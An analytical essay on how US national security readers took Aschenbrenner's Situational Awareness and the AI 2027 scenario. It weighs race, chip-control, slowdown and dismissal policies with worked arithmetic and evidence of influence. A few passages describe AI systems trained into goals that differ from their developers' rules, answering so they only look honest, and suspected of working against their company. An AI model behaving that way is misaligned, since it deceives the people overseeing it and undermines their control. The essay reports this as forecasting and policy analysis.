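# Warning or call to race? How national security readers took Situational Awareness and AI 2027

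## What the two scenarios are and how to tell how they were read

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) are long forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they can. Both treat 2027 as a plausible date for AGI and describe a contest for it between the United States and China. They have been read well outside the AI industry, including by people who work on American national security, who disagree about how to respond to them.

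Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on a team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, counted 165 pages, five chapters and 50,000 words, and cautioned that an AI investor is "not a disinterested party". The essay is a first-person argument that extends past trends in computing power and algorithms to reach AGI by 2027, then turns to what comes after it, to China, and to a government AGI project that he expects by 2027 or 2028. When he announced the essay, Aschenbrenner gave his motive in an investor's terms: "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI." He also openly favors a particular policy, writing that the United States must win.

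*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 as the first major release of the AI Futures Project, a new forecasting nonprofit. According to the group's *About Us* page, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. It tells a story, in dated instalments from mid-2025, about an invented American company called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent. In October 2027 a committee must decide whether to keep using an AI that some researchers suspect of working against the company, and the story then splits into a race ending and a slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they aimed for predictive accuracy and call the scenario "not a recommendation or exhortation". They thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat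 later.

AI 2027 draws partly on about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which people play governments or companies in an imagined crisis. The AI Futures Project also runs the game for outsiders. It takes four hours and eight to fourteen players, and it opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman AI programmer and China has stolen a copy. Some congressional staffers know the premise from playing it.

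### The terms the two texts share

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest the gap could be as wide as the one between people and frogs. AI might get from human level to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that follows once AI systems do the research that improves AI systems.

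Kokotajlo and his colleagues quantify this with a "progress multiplier", which compares the pace of a company's algorithmic research with and without AI help. In *AI 2027* the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, so a week of research with AI help yields as much progress as a week and a half without it. The multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027 and about 50 that September. Because they attribute only about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times faster. Aschenbrenner expects algorithmic progress to speed up by a roughly similar amount, with a decade's worth in a year or less. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages were arguably already visible, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents.

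A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. In the story, OpenBrain trains its models to follow a written set of rules. But most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions, there is no way in training to distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. The goals that score best are different from the ones in OpenBrain's rules.

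The last term, decisive strategic advantage, means a technological lead so large that its holder could overpower all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small lead could become one in steps. Once AI does the research, the lead grows by itself because the leader's systems improve faster than anyone else's. The leader then applies that research capacity to weapons and factories until it can easily disable an opponent's defences. This is the basis of the race argument, the claim that the United States must reach AGI or superintelligence before China and should speed up to do so.

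The argument also assumes, as Amadori and colleagues make explicit, that whoever builds superintelligence can keep it under control. Without that assumption, much the same forecast ends with humanity losing power to its machines or dying out. Both Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo's team expect a lead to matter enormously, and both regard control as an unsolved problem, so readers can take either scenario as a call to race or as a warning.

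### The race story before 2024

The security audience consists of defence and intelligence officials, congressional committees and commissions, the think tanks and journals that write for them, and the contractors that sell to them. By June 2024, this audience had been reading about an AI race for seven years.

China's State Council released its AI plan on 20 July 2017. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and aims to reach "world-leading levels" by 2030. It also lists what China lacked, including high-end chips, and calls for safe and controllable development. Americans paid more attention to the target than to the caveats. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words* brought the translation to US Air Force readers. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) reports that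 some Americans saw the plan as the start of a new technological competition. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) had already noted increasing talk of an "arms race", citing as its main example Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would lead the world.

Even the idea of a race to AGI goes back that far. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), citing The New Yorker, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI appealed to American intelligence officials in 2017 for billions of dollars of public money, so that his company could keep pace with a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" that he said was already under way. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

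Congress had meanwhile created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose 15 members came from technology, business, universities and the security services. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it, and former deputy defence secretary Robert Work was vice chair. The final report came out on 1 March 2021. Schmidt and Work wrote in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and asked for $40 billion for research and perhaps $35 billion for domestic chip factories. In *Chapter 9*, the commission urged the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published its approval the same day in *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and the defence contractor Booz Allen soon issued a response repeating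 the warning that America was unprepared.

The next step was to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced the change of doctrine on 16 September 2022 in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but Sullivan said it must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

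Three weeks later the Commerce Department imposed export controls, here meaning US limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists what they cover: high-performance chips, supercomputers, and supplies for any Chinese factory making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. If the factory is Chinese-owned, Washington will by default refuse a licence. One of the officials announcing the controls cited China's 2030 goal. The controls came before OpenAI released ChatGPT and twenty months before Aschenbrenner published.

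### Four policies a reader can take away

A reader persuaded by either forecast may decide that America should build faster, with more data centres, power plants and public money, and fewer rules for developers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) links the demand for fewer rules to language used in Congress, where one House Republican told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". Democrats in the same debate replied that well-designed rules can help innovation, but agreed that China must not dominate the field.

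Holding the rival back is a separate policy. It relies on chip controls and laboratory security, which means guarding both a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and the ideas behind its design. Both texts give reasons for this policy. Aschenbrenner complains that American laboratories are practically handing their secrets to Beijing, and in *AI 2027* Chinese spies copy OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. The policy can conflict with building faster. Transformer reports that the chipmaker Nvidia opposes chip controls, arguing that America wins by selling its technology to the world, while the AI company Anthropic wants them tightened. Both firms present their position as the way to keep America ahead.

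Other readers conclude that the two countries should slow down or negotiate. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could end in defeat, war, or a winning system that nobody controls, so they want Washington to work on safety alone and with others. Kokotajlo's team endorse choosing to slow down rather than race, though they do not recommend either ending as a roadmap.

A reader can also dismiss the forecast. Axios wrote in 2024 that most experts did not expect the chatbots of the time to lead to AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, later called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". A reader who dismisses AGI can still want to win the race. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, shared the administration's enthusiasm for beating China. He defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which means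 that selling chips to China can count as winning.

Many readers combine these policies. Sullivan's speech paired $52 billion for the American chip industry with tighter controls. Aschenbrenner wants computing clusters on American soil, tightly secured laboratories, and a lead long enough to use part of it for safety, which could mean pausing for months at the critical moment. Someone who quotes him to support chip controls does not necessarily endorse his other proposals.

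### Weighing the evidence of a reading

The best evidence of what readers took from a text is a statement in which an official or analyst names the text and explains what it changed. For example, *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that at a public briefing on 13 October the Bureau of Industry and Security connected the 2022 export controls to Sullivan's phrase about the lead. Such statements can be unreliable, because people misremember and some have reasons to inflate or hide an influence. Praise alone is also not enough. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommended *AI 2027* because scenarios of its kind can "help notice important questions", but this does not show what policy, if any, he drew from it.

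An explicit citation ranks next. It shows that a writer used the text, possibly to support the opposite of what its author wanted. Rendall and colleagues, for example, cite Aschenbrenner's chapter on China for the claim that the first to reach superintelligence might take over the world, then argue against racing.

A policy that merely resembles the text is much weaker evidence, and a little arithmetic explains why. What matters is how probable the policy was with the text's influence, compared with how probable it was without it. By Bayes' rule:

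odds of influence afterwards = odds beforehand × P(policy, if influenced) / P(policy, if not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official would have a 90% chance of backing tighter chip controls if persuaded by Aschenbrenner's essay, and an 80% chance otherwise. Someone who initially put the probability of influence at 50% should raise it to only about 53% after seeing the official back the controls. If the chance without the essay had been 10%, the same observation would raise the probability to 90%. A call for chip controls after June 2024 is close to the 80% case, because the commission and Sullivan had already supported them. A proposal to spend part of a two-year lead on safety research would be much stronger evidence of influence.

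A text can also resemble a policy because the text copied it. In *Situational Awareness* Aschenbrenner praises the existing chip controls as "incredibly prescient", and in *AI 2027* those controls have left DeepCent short of computing power before the contest properly begins. Kokotajlo had predicted sweeping controls in an earlier scenario, in August 2021. An official and an essayist may also sound alike because they absorbed the same material, without either having read the other. Rendall and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which came out a decade before Aschenbrenner's essay, for the idea that superintelligence could bring world domination. Transformer reports that talk of imminent AGI and decisive strategic advantage spread through Washington policy circles after ChatGPT appeared.

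The last kind of evidence is a critic's later attribution. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), the technology analyst Paul Triolo traces the 2022 controls to a fear that China might reach AGI first. The Commerce Department's announcement gave other grounds, including weapons development, military planning and surveillance, and did not mention AGI. Triolo may still be right, since officials do not publish all their reasons. Transformer cites reporting by WIRED that credits much of the groundwork to a small circle that included a former researcher on existential risk, and that reporting makes the claim credible. Transformer also places Aschenbrenner's "widely read" essay among the writings that spread the race story, but names no official who changed course because of it. A critic making this kind of attribution is usually inferring influence from resemblance, with hindsight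 and a case to make. If the critic has interviewed the officials, what they said counts as their own statement.

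## Situational Awareness: the argument that safety needs an American lead

Aschenbrenner argues for an American lead in "The Free World Must Prevail", the chapter of *Situational Awareness* about China. In outline the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage.
2. China can compete, by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms.
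3. A dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent.
4. In a tight race, neither side can afford to be careful.
5. Treaties will not hold, because breaking one would be too easy and too rewarding.
6. So the United States and its allies must lead by a wide margin, spend part of it on safety, and use their position to make other countries accept safety rules.

Aschenbrenner calls such a margin a "healthy lead" and suggests two years. This goes further than the plain race argument, in which coming first is enough. He thinks finishing barely ahead after a reckless race would probably be "a pyrrhic victory" for America.

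### What a lead is worth in war

Situational Awareness supports its military premise with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops were well dug in. The American-led coalition barely matched them in numbers, yet the ground war lasted only 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost over 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to the coalition's 20-to-30-year lead in technology such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors.

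Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's 20- to 30-year technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. Billions of automated scientists might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so two or three years would be worth at least 20 or 30. Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner expects the advantage to overcome those too. Better sensors would find submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile that was still launched.

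The comparison is weakest on production. The coalition went to war with weapons it had already built, whereas a country two years ahead in AI would at first have only better designs. Aschenbrenner relies on the robot factories here, but concedes that unknown frictions could slow things down. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest that military strength may still depend on large numbers of weapons, and that slow progress in robotics would limit how many a country could build. They also suggest that being one step ahead in AI capability may never be enough to dominate a rival, and that the leader might need to be many steps ahead.

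Aschenbrenner's argument that China can compete starts with electricity. In a decade China added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, and he expects power to limit the largest computing clusters more than chips will. He judged that China could already make chips only two to three times worse value than Nvidia's, but that it lacked the algorithms. He thought the American advantage there might soon be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but that Chinese spies could steal it almost at will. So in his account the United States already has most of the lead it needs, and the urgent task is to protect that lead from theft.

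Aschenbrenner fears that dictatorship could become permanent, because robot police, reliable lie detection and a perfectly obedient army would prevent the revolts and coups that have threatened past dictators. This fear does not depend on American values being the right ones. He writes that he does not know what the right values are, so he wants societies that can correct their mistakes.

### Why he expects treaties to fail

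Aschenbrenner gave his fullest case against a treaty in *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), an interview of more than four hours with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel when the essay came out. Nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s, he said, because the result was stable. If two countries cut their arsenals from 60,000 warheads to 10,000 and one secretly builds another 10,000, each can still destroy the other, so cheating gains very little. An agreement to go down to zero would be unstable, because the first country to build a single bomb would overturn it. He also cited Germany's crash programme to build an air force between the wars, when its neighbours had largely disarmed.

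Situational Awareness argues that a pause on the brink of superintelligence would be unstable, much like an agreement to cut nuclear weapons to zero. If a three-month lead is enough to win, a country can win by secretly resuming work for three months. Each side knows this about the other, so even a government that wanted to comply would be afraid to.

Patel objected that data centres are easier to watch than missiles. Satellites can see them, their power use reveals them, and they cannot move. A country that caught another cheating could destroy the site with a cruise missile. Aschenbrenner replied that this vulnerability is dangerous, because whoever is behind will be tempted to strike first. That is a serious worry, but it does not answer Patel's point that cheating would be hard to hide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favour cooperation, give a better answer. Better algorithms do not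 depend on huge data centres, so progress could continue where no satellite would see it. They want verification and penalties strong enough to deter cheating, but admit that there are few concrete proposals for the penalties.

The case against treaties also requires that a lead of months be decisive. The Gulf War comparison supports a claim about a lead of years. Aschenbrenner says only that it is "plausible" that a lead of months would be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid. If domination takes years, a three-month violation achieves much less and the other side has time to respond.

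### What a six-month delay costs

Aschenbrenner writes that safety might require a delay of six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. He says that a lead of two years rather than two months could "make all the difference" but does not do the sum, which is simple:

lead left = lead at the start − (length of the delay × rival's speed)

Speed here is relative to the rival's pace before the delay, and the lead is in months of progress at that pace. With a delay of six months:

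| Rival's response | Starting 24 months ahead | Starting 2 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its pace | 18 months ahead | 4 months behind |
| Doubles its pace | 12 months ahead | 10 months behind |
| Quadruples its pace | Level | 22 months behind |

A six-month delay uses up a quarter of a two-year lead but is three times as long as a two-month lead. A country two months ahead can stop for at most two months before its rival catches up, or one month if the rival doubles its pace.

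An intelligence explosion would make the short lead even worse. A rival 24 months behind would probably spend the whole delay doing research at human speed, but one two months behind would reach the point where the leader stopped and have the remaining four months of the delay to itself. If AI does a decade of research in a year, as Aschenbrenner expects, those four months would produce 40 months of progress at the old pace.

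He also mentions a softer option: keeping work going but shifting most of the computing power to alignment, the research that aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. In the interview he talked of doing this for three months, with 90% of the computing power going to alignment. If progress slows in proportion, the delay is 2.7 months, which is still longer than a two-month lead.

These calculations assume that China doesn't steal the model's weights. If it copies them on the first day of the delay, the lead falls to zero, however long it was. Aschenbrenner also wants the lead for military superiority, which limits how much of it can be used for safety. If superiority requires a one-year lead, a country 24 months ahead can delay for 12 months. If it requires a two-year lead, even a six-month delay gives up part of the advantage that the race was meant to secure.

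### Where he warns and where he exhorts

Aschenbrenner's warnings are mostly about a race in which the United States and China are only months apart. Both would hurry towards AI systems far smarter than people, with no time for the important decisions, while new weapons repeatedly upset the balance between them. He thinks the world relied too much on luck to get through the Cold War, and that the destruction this time could be a thousand times greater. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the chapter on security, he warned that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He wrote that a spy could learn secrets without breaking in, just by going to a party in San Francisco.

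His exhortations are just as plain. He insists that the United States must win, and he writes that American AI companies have a duty to work with the military. The last chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, puts both kinds of statement side by side in a short creed. He first writes that "America must lead," and from this he concludes that the country cannot simply pause and must build power plants quickly. He then writes, "We need to not screw it up," and reminds readers that the safety risks are real.

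Aschenbrenner opposes stopping before America has a secure lead, but wants it to be able to stop once it does. These views are consistent because the lead is supposed to give America time to be cautious. Any policy defended in his name should therefore be judged by whether it widens the lead. Faster research alone may not do so. If China copies each American advance as soon as it appears, doubling the pace of American research doubles China's pace as well, and both countries reach the dangerous stage sooner with no lead between them. Guarding the laboratories would, by his own reasoning, do more for safety. A reader who remembers "must win" but forgets the security chapter could end up supporting the race Aschenbrenner warns against.

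### "The Project"

Private companies would struggle to use even a long lead for safety. Suppose an American company is 24 months ahead of China but only two months ahead of another American company. It cannot stop for six months without falling behind its American rival, so the companies would all have to stop together, which Aschenbrenner doubts they would do. In *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the government will take charge through "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

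Situational Awareness bases its forecast of government intervention on two precedents, Covid and the atomic bomb. In early 2020 Aschenbrenner watched American officials dismiss Covid, then saw the country shut down and Congress appropriate more than 10% of GDP within weeks. The response to the atomic bomb took longer. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects Washington to be late and clumsy again. He thinks it will act once AI is automating office work, people have seen a frightening demonstration of what it can do, and perhaps a scandal has broken over Chinese spying on AI. He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which need not involve outright nationalisation. The AI companies would merge more or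 less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

The chapter is full of recommendations, although Aschenbrenner says that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He argues that only a government can keep out Chinese spies, provide a sane chain of command and make the hard decisions about safety. He calls The Project the only sane option and says that an earlier start would be better. He suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials. He also wants democracies to develop superintelligence jointly under a pact modelled on the secret wartime agreement in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. The New Atlantis, in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial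 General Intelligence*, accurately says that he "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project.

The forecast could come true and the recommendation could still be a mistake. Aschenbrenner accepts this, writing that The Project is inevitable but will not inevitably be good. As of May 2026, there was little evidence for the forecast. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that most of the essay's technical predictions were on track or better, but that the companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition. Washington had loosened its export controls. Aschenbrenner's deadline for The Project is 2028, so the forecast has not yet failed.

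Patel objected mainly to the recommendation. He asked why a president should have this much power if no chief executive should. Aschenbrenner answered that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American government for more than 200 years, while the special governance of the AI companies failed its first test. Patel replied that the public institutions had nearly broken several times too, and that superintelligence would make it much easier for a government to overpower its citizens. Aschenbrenner's own chapter on China gives that reply some support, because a perfectly obedient robot army would protect an American strongman as well as a Chinese one. His answer is to train the AI systems to follow the Constitution, which works only if the alignment problem has been solved.

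### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

A lead gives its holder time, but the holder can use that time for something other than safety. Aschenbrenner saw this happen at OpenAI, which recruited people to his old team with a commitment to give the team's work 20% of the company's computing power. In the interview he said the company later decided not to keep that commitment.

Patel asked why defence officials, who know much less about alignment, would be any more careful. "They might not be," Aschenbrenner said. His best reply is that companies racing each other, with China holding copies of their models, could not slow down even if they wanted to, whereas a government with a clear lead could at least choose to. He also trusts that the science will improve and that, if the danger is real, the evidence will become clear enough for a free society to act on. He worries most about ambiguous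 evidence, which is when a lead is most valuable.

This is a good defence of having a lead, but it gives little reason to expect that anyone would use the lead to slow down. In the crisis he describes, alignment tests look doubtful just as intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights, and an official would have to order a three-month delay despite the reported theft. Rules agreed beforehand might help. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features for such a government project, including risk thresholds and procedures for pausing.

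Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to another drawback of hurrying, which comes before any delay. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability. Suppose AGI is 24 months away at the normal pace and 12 at double speed. Hurrying gains 12 months on a rival whose pace does not change, but it also takes 12 months away from safety research. A six-month delay at the end would restore only half of that research time.

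Aschenbrenner could answer that the later months are worth more. Researchers would by then be able to study the dangerous systems directly, and he expects automated researchers to do much of the alignment work. At ten times the human pace, they would do five years of work in six months. That may be right for technical problems, provided people can trust what the automated researchers report. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that faster research helps much less with legislation, public debate or negotiations with Beijing, which nobody can speed up at will.

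### Does seeking a lead make the race closer?

If the United States speeds up and China does the same, the American lead may not grow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum analyse this as a game in which each country either races or holds back. They start with the payoffs a supporter of racing would assign. They then lower the payoff for both countries racing, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone, because coming first may not bring domination.

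| Outcome for the United States | Supporter of racing | After their objections |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Only the United States races | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
| Only China races | 0 | 0 |

In the supporter's version, racing is better whatever China does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that after their changes racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only of strict dominance, because racing now ties with holding back if China holds back and is still better (1 against 0) if China races. If China's choice were fixed, the United States would lose nothing by racing.

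Their argument therefore depends on American restraint making Chinese restraint more likely. Suppose China races with probability *p* if the United States races, and with probability *q* if the United States holds back. On the revised payoffs, racing is worth 3 − 2*p* on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3*q*, so holding back is better when *q* is less than two-thirds of *p*. If China is certain to match an American race, American restraint is the better choice when it brings the chance of a Chinese race below 67%. On the supporter's payoffs, it would have to bring that chance below 33%. The exact thresholds mean little, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only as a ranking, but the two sides clearly disagree about how much China's effort depends on America's.

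Aschenbrenner argues that Beijing will see the trillion-dollar clusters and the software engineers losing their work to AI, and will draw its own conclusions whatever Washington says. He presents this as an assumption the United States should plan on, and admits that the Chinese government might prove incompetent or stifle AI with regulation. He accepts that Americans can influence the timing. He told Patel that he probably would not be discussing the subject in public if the laboratories were secure, because he would not want to "wake up the CCP more".

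His stronger reply is that a wide enough lead would end the race. Once both governments could see that America would win, America would offer China non-interference, a share of the benefits and an agreed ratio of computing power in return for safety rules and an end to the arms race. This deal could survive cheating that would wreck a treaty between equals, because a country that starts 24 months behind and gains three months by cheating is still 21 months behind. The game in the table has no outcome in which one side gets far ahead and then slows down.

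The lead is hard to reach safely, because a government that expects to lose for good has every reason to act before the lead becomes permanent. Patel asked why China would not invade Taiwan or blow up an American data centre. Aschenbrenner said that the United States would probably have to protect its data centres with the threat of nuclear retaliation, as it once protected West Berlin, and called this "a terrible option". He also said that America should be preparing cyber-sabotage against the Chinese project, which would give Beijing another reason to hurry. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) avoids part of this problem. It also favours a longer American lead, to allow more time to manage the risks and to strengthen Washington's position in negotiations, but it recommends laying the groundwork for international cooperation at the same time rather than after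 victory.

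## How security readers received Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner wrote *Situational Awareness* partly for officials, but most of the people whose reactions are on record were not officials. They include a manager at a farm-robotics company, a former president's daughter, a couple of bloggers, a few computer scientists and several investors. People in government may well have read the essay without commenting publicly, so the record probably understates its audience.

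### The reply in Lawfare

Eight weeks after *Situational Awareness* came out, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) gave many reasons to doubt it. The article appeared in Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Trent Kannegieter worked at Blue River Technology, a robotics company, and was about to start law school at Yale.

Kannegieter accused Aschenbrenner of relying on a series of "leaps of faith" to predict AGI by 2027. He said the prediction assumes that GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, was about as capable as a bright high-school student, that language models can reason, that good training data will not run out, and that researchers will stop models from making things up. To dispute the claim about reasoning, he cited tests in which models trained on the statement that A is B could not reliably work out that B is A. He also pointed to ARC, a set of abstract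 puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. He cited a median estimate that high-quality public training data could run out by 2028, and complained that the word "hallucination" appears once in the paper's 165 pages.

He worried most about how governments might use the date. Leaders who think a contest is existential and nearly over "could potentially rationalize almost anything" to win it, he wrote. As a precedent he cited the domino theory, the Cold War belief that if one country fell to communism, its neighbours would follow. He blamed it for American support of coups in Latin America and for the Vietnam War. He feared that officials in a hurry would nationalise laboratories or limit the role of foreign researchers, damaging the research and collaboration that safety needs. With ten more years, he thought, researchers could make progress on alignment and governments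 could build some trust.

This is the fourth policy, dismissing the forecast, though Kannegieter agreed with Aschenbrenner that the world was unprepared for AGI. His technical case looks weaker now than when he made it. He relied on a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of automating work like their own by 2060, but Dubach found in May 2026 that most of the technical predictions in Situational Awareness were on track or ahead of schedule. This also undermines much of his policy case, because he called emergency measures unnecessary when there was plenty of time. His warning that frightened governments overreach does not depend on when AGI arrives. Neither does the case for guarding the laboratories, which he did not discuss, since a stolen model would be useful to China whether AGI arrived in 2027 or 2037.

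The blog post *The AI guys meet national security* complained in June 2024 that much of *Situational Awareness* restated an old idea, the technological singularity, and that its turn to security had "disturbing features". Other critics accused Aschenbrenner of securitisation, or presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that extraordinary measures seem justified. War on the Rocks, an online journal where officers and defence analysts often argue about new technology, seems to have published no reply.

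### Ivanka Trump's post

In September 2024 Ivanka Trump recommended *Situational Awareness* on social media. She had advised her father in his first administration but held no office at the time. Donald Trump won the presidency again that November, and commentators have since cited her post as a sign of how widely the essay spread.

The post shows that *Situational Awareness* had reached the next president's family, but not that he had read it or that she favoured any of its policies. The president's own slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, sounds like Aschenbrenner, but American politicians had talked about an AI race since 2017. The new administration then loosened the chip controls that Aschenbrenner had praised.

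The newsletter post *Panda vs. Eagle* appeared within days of hers. It agreed with much of Aschenbrenner's analysis but recommended the opposite policy. Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows how to control AI systems much smarter than people, so the post argued that an American victory might kill Americans along with everyone else. It also argued that if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, China and Russia have a strong reason to attack before the United States gets it.

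Cooperation makes sense only if China might also hold back, and the author offered some evidence that it might. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of computing's Turing Award, had warned that reckless development could threaten humanity, and President Xi had sent Yao a letter of praise in June. The author wanted Washington to use an upcoming meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and an upcoming summit in Paris to keep Beijing in talks.

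One reader accepted most of Aschenbrenner's premises and argued for negotiation. But this reader worked for Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and may well have preferred cooperation before reading the essay.

### Guarding the laboratories or building faster

Readers can follow Aschenbrenner's advice on security without following his advice on power plants and computing clusters, and there is clearer evidence that the security advice had influence.

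*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how a government programme might work, credits Leopold Aschenbrenner's "influential manifesto" with bringing the idea of such a programme into the mainstream. It also mentions a congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI. The main risk it discusses is theft. It describes all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers inside them. Its citation of *Situational Awareness* shows that people working on laboratory security knew the essay and thought it had changed the debate, though they could have come to their fears about espionage by another route.

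Congress heard similar warnings. *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, told a subcommittee that the government has a "critical national security interest" in protecting AI companies' trade secrets. It added that the companies' timelines for AGI might be too optimistic. *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026) told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that "we are in a race" and described how China was acquiring American AI by legal and illegal means.

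These witnesses sound like Aschenbrenner, which is only weak evidence that Situational Awareness influenced them. Alperovitch, for example, co-founded the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike and had been warning about Chinese hackers for more than a decade. He would almost certainly have given similar testimony if Aschenbrenner had never published.

Before he wrote the essay, Aschenbrenner wrote a memo at OpenAI that called its protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient", according to a profile in Fortune from autumn 2025. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says the memo was the real reason, while the company says he leaked internal information and denies that his security concerns led to his departure.

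Readers who took up the call to build faster and credited Aschenbrenner with it are harder to find. Most of the evidence comes from people who feared that someone would take it up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI and admired the essay, told Fortune that its message had reached Washington just as enthusiasts for rapid development were gaining power. Aaronson expected them to use the essay whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them. Fortune summarizes the message as acceleration "at all costs", which leaves out the healthy lead and the months of delay that the lead is meant to allow. If officials learned about the essay mainly through summaries like this, they saw only the argument for racing.

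Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) goes further and says Aschenbrenner drew up a "road map for a new Cold War with China". The socialist magazine's larger complaint is that Silicon Valley uses fear of China to escape regulation. That complaint has good support, but the best examples do not involve Aschenbrenner. Transformer traces the tactic to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that a safety-testing bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

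The Trump administration wanted to build quickly, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for fewer regulations and faster construction of data centres. But according to Transformer, the plan aimed to get the world to adopt American technology, and several officials around it did not expect AGI soon. An administration following Aschenbrenner would have had a different reason for building and would have kept chips from China.

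### Where the claim of influence comes from

Writers often say that *Situational Awareness* was influential in Washington. Fortune goes furthest, claiming that policymakers and national security officials circulated the essay "like the juiciest classified NSA assessment", but it names no official who did so. It describes its interviewees as Aschenbrenner's friends, former colleagues and acquaintances, along with investors and Silicon Valley insiders. Some of them may know what officials were reading, since Fortune also reports that Aschenbrenner holds private discussions with policymakers, but this is second-hand evidence at best.

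Aaronson, a computer scientist, told Fortune that his first reaction to Situational Awareness was to sense that "some general or national security person" would read it and decide to act. This was a guess about the future, and he did not say that any general had done so.

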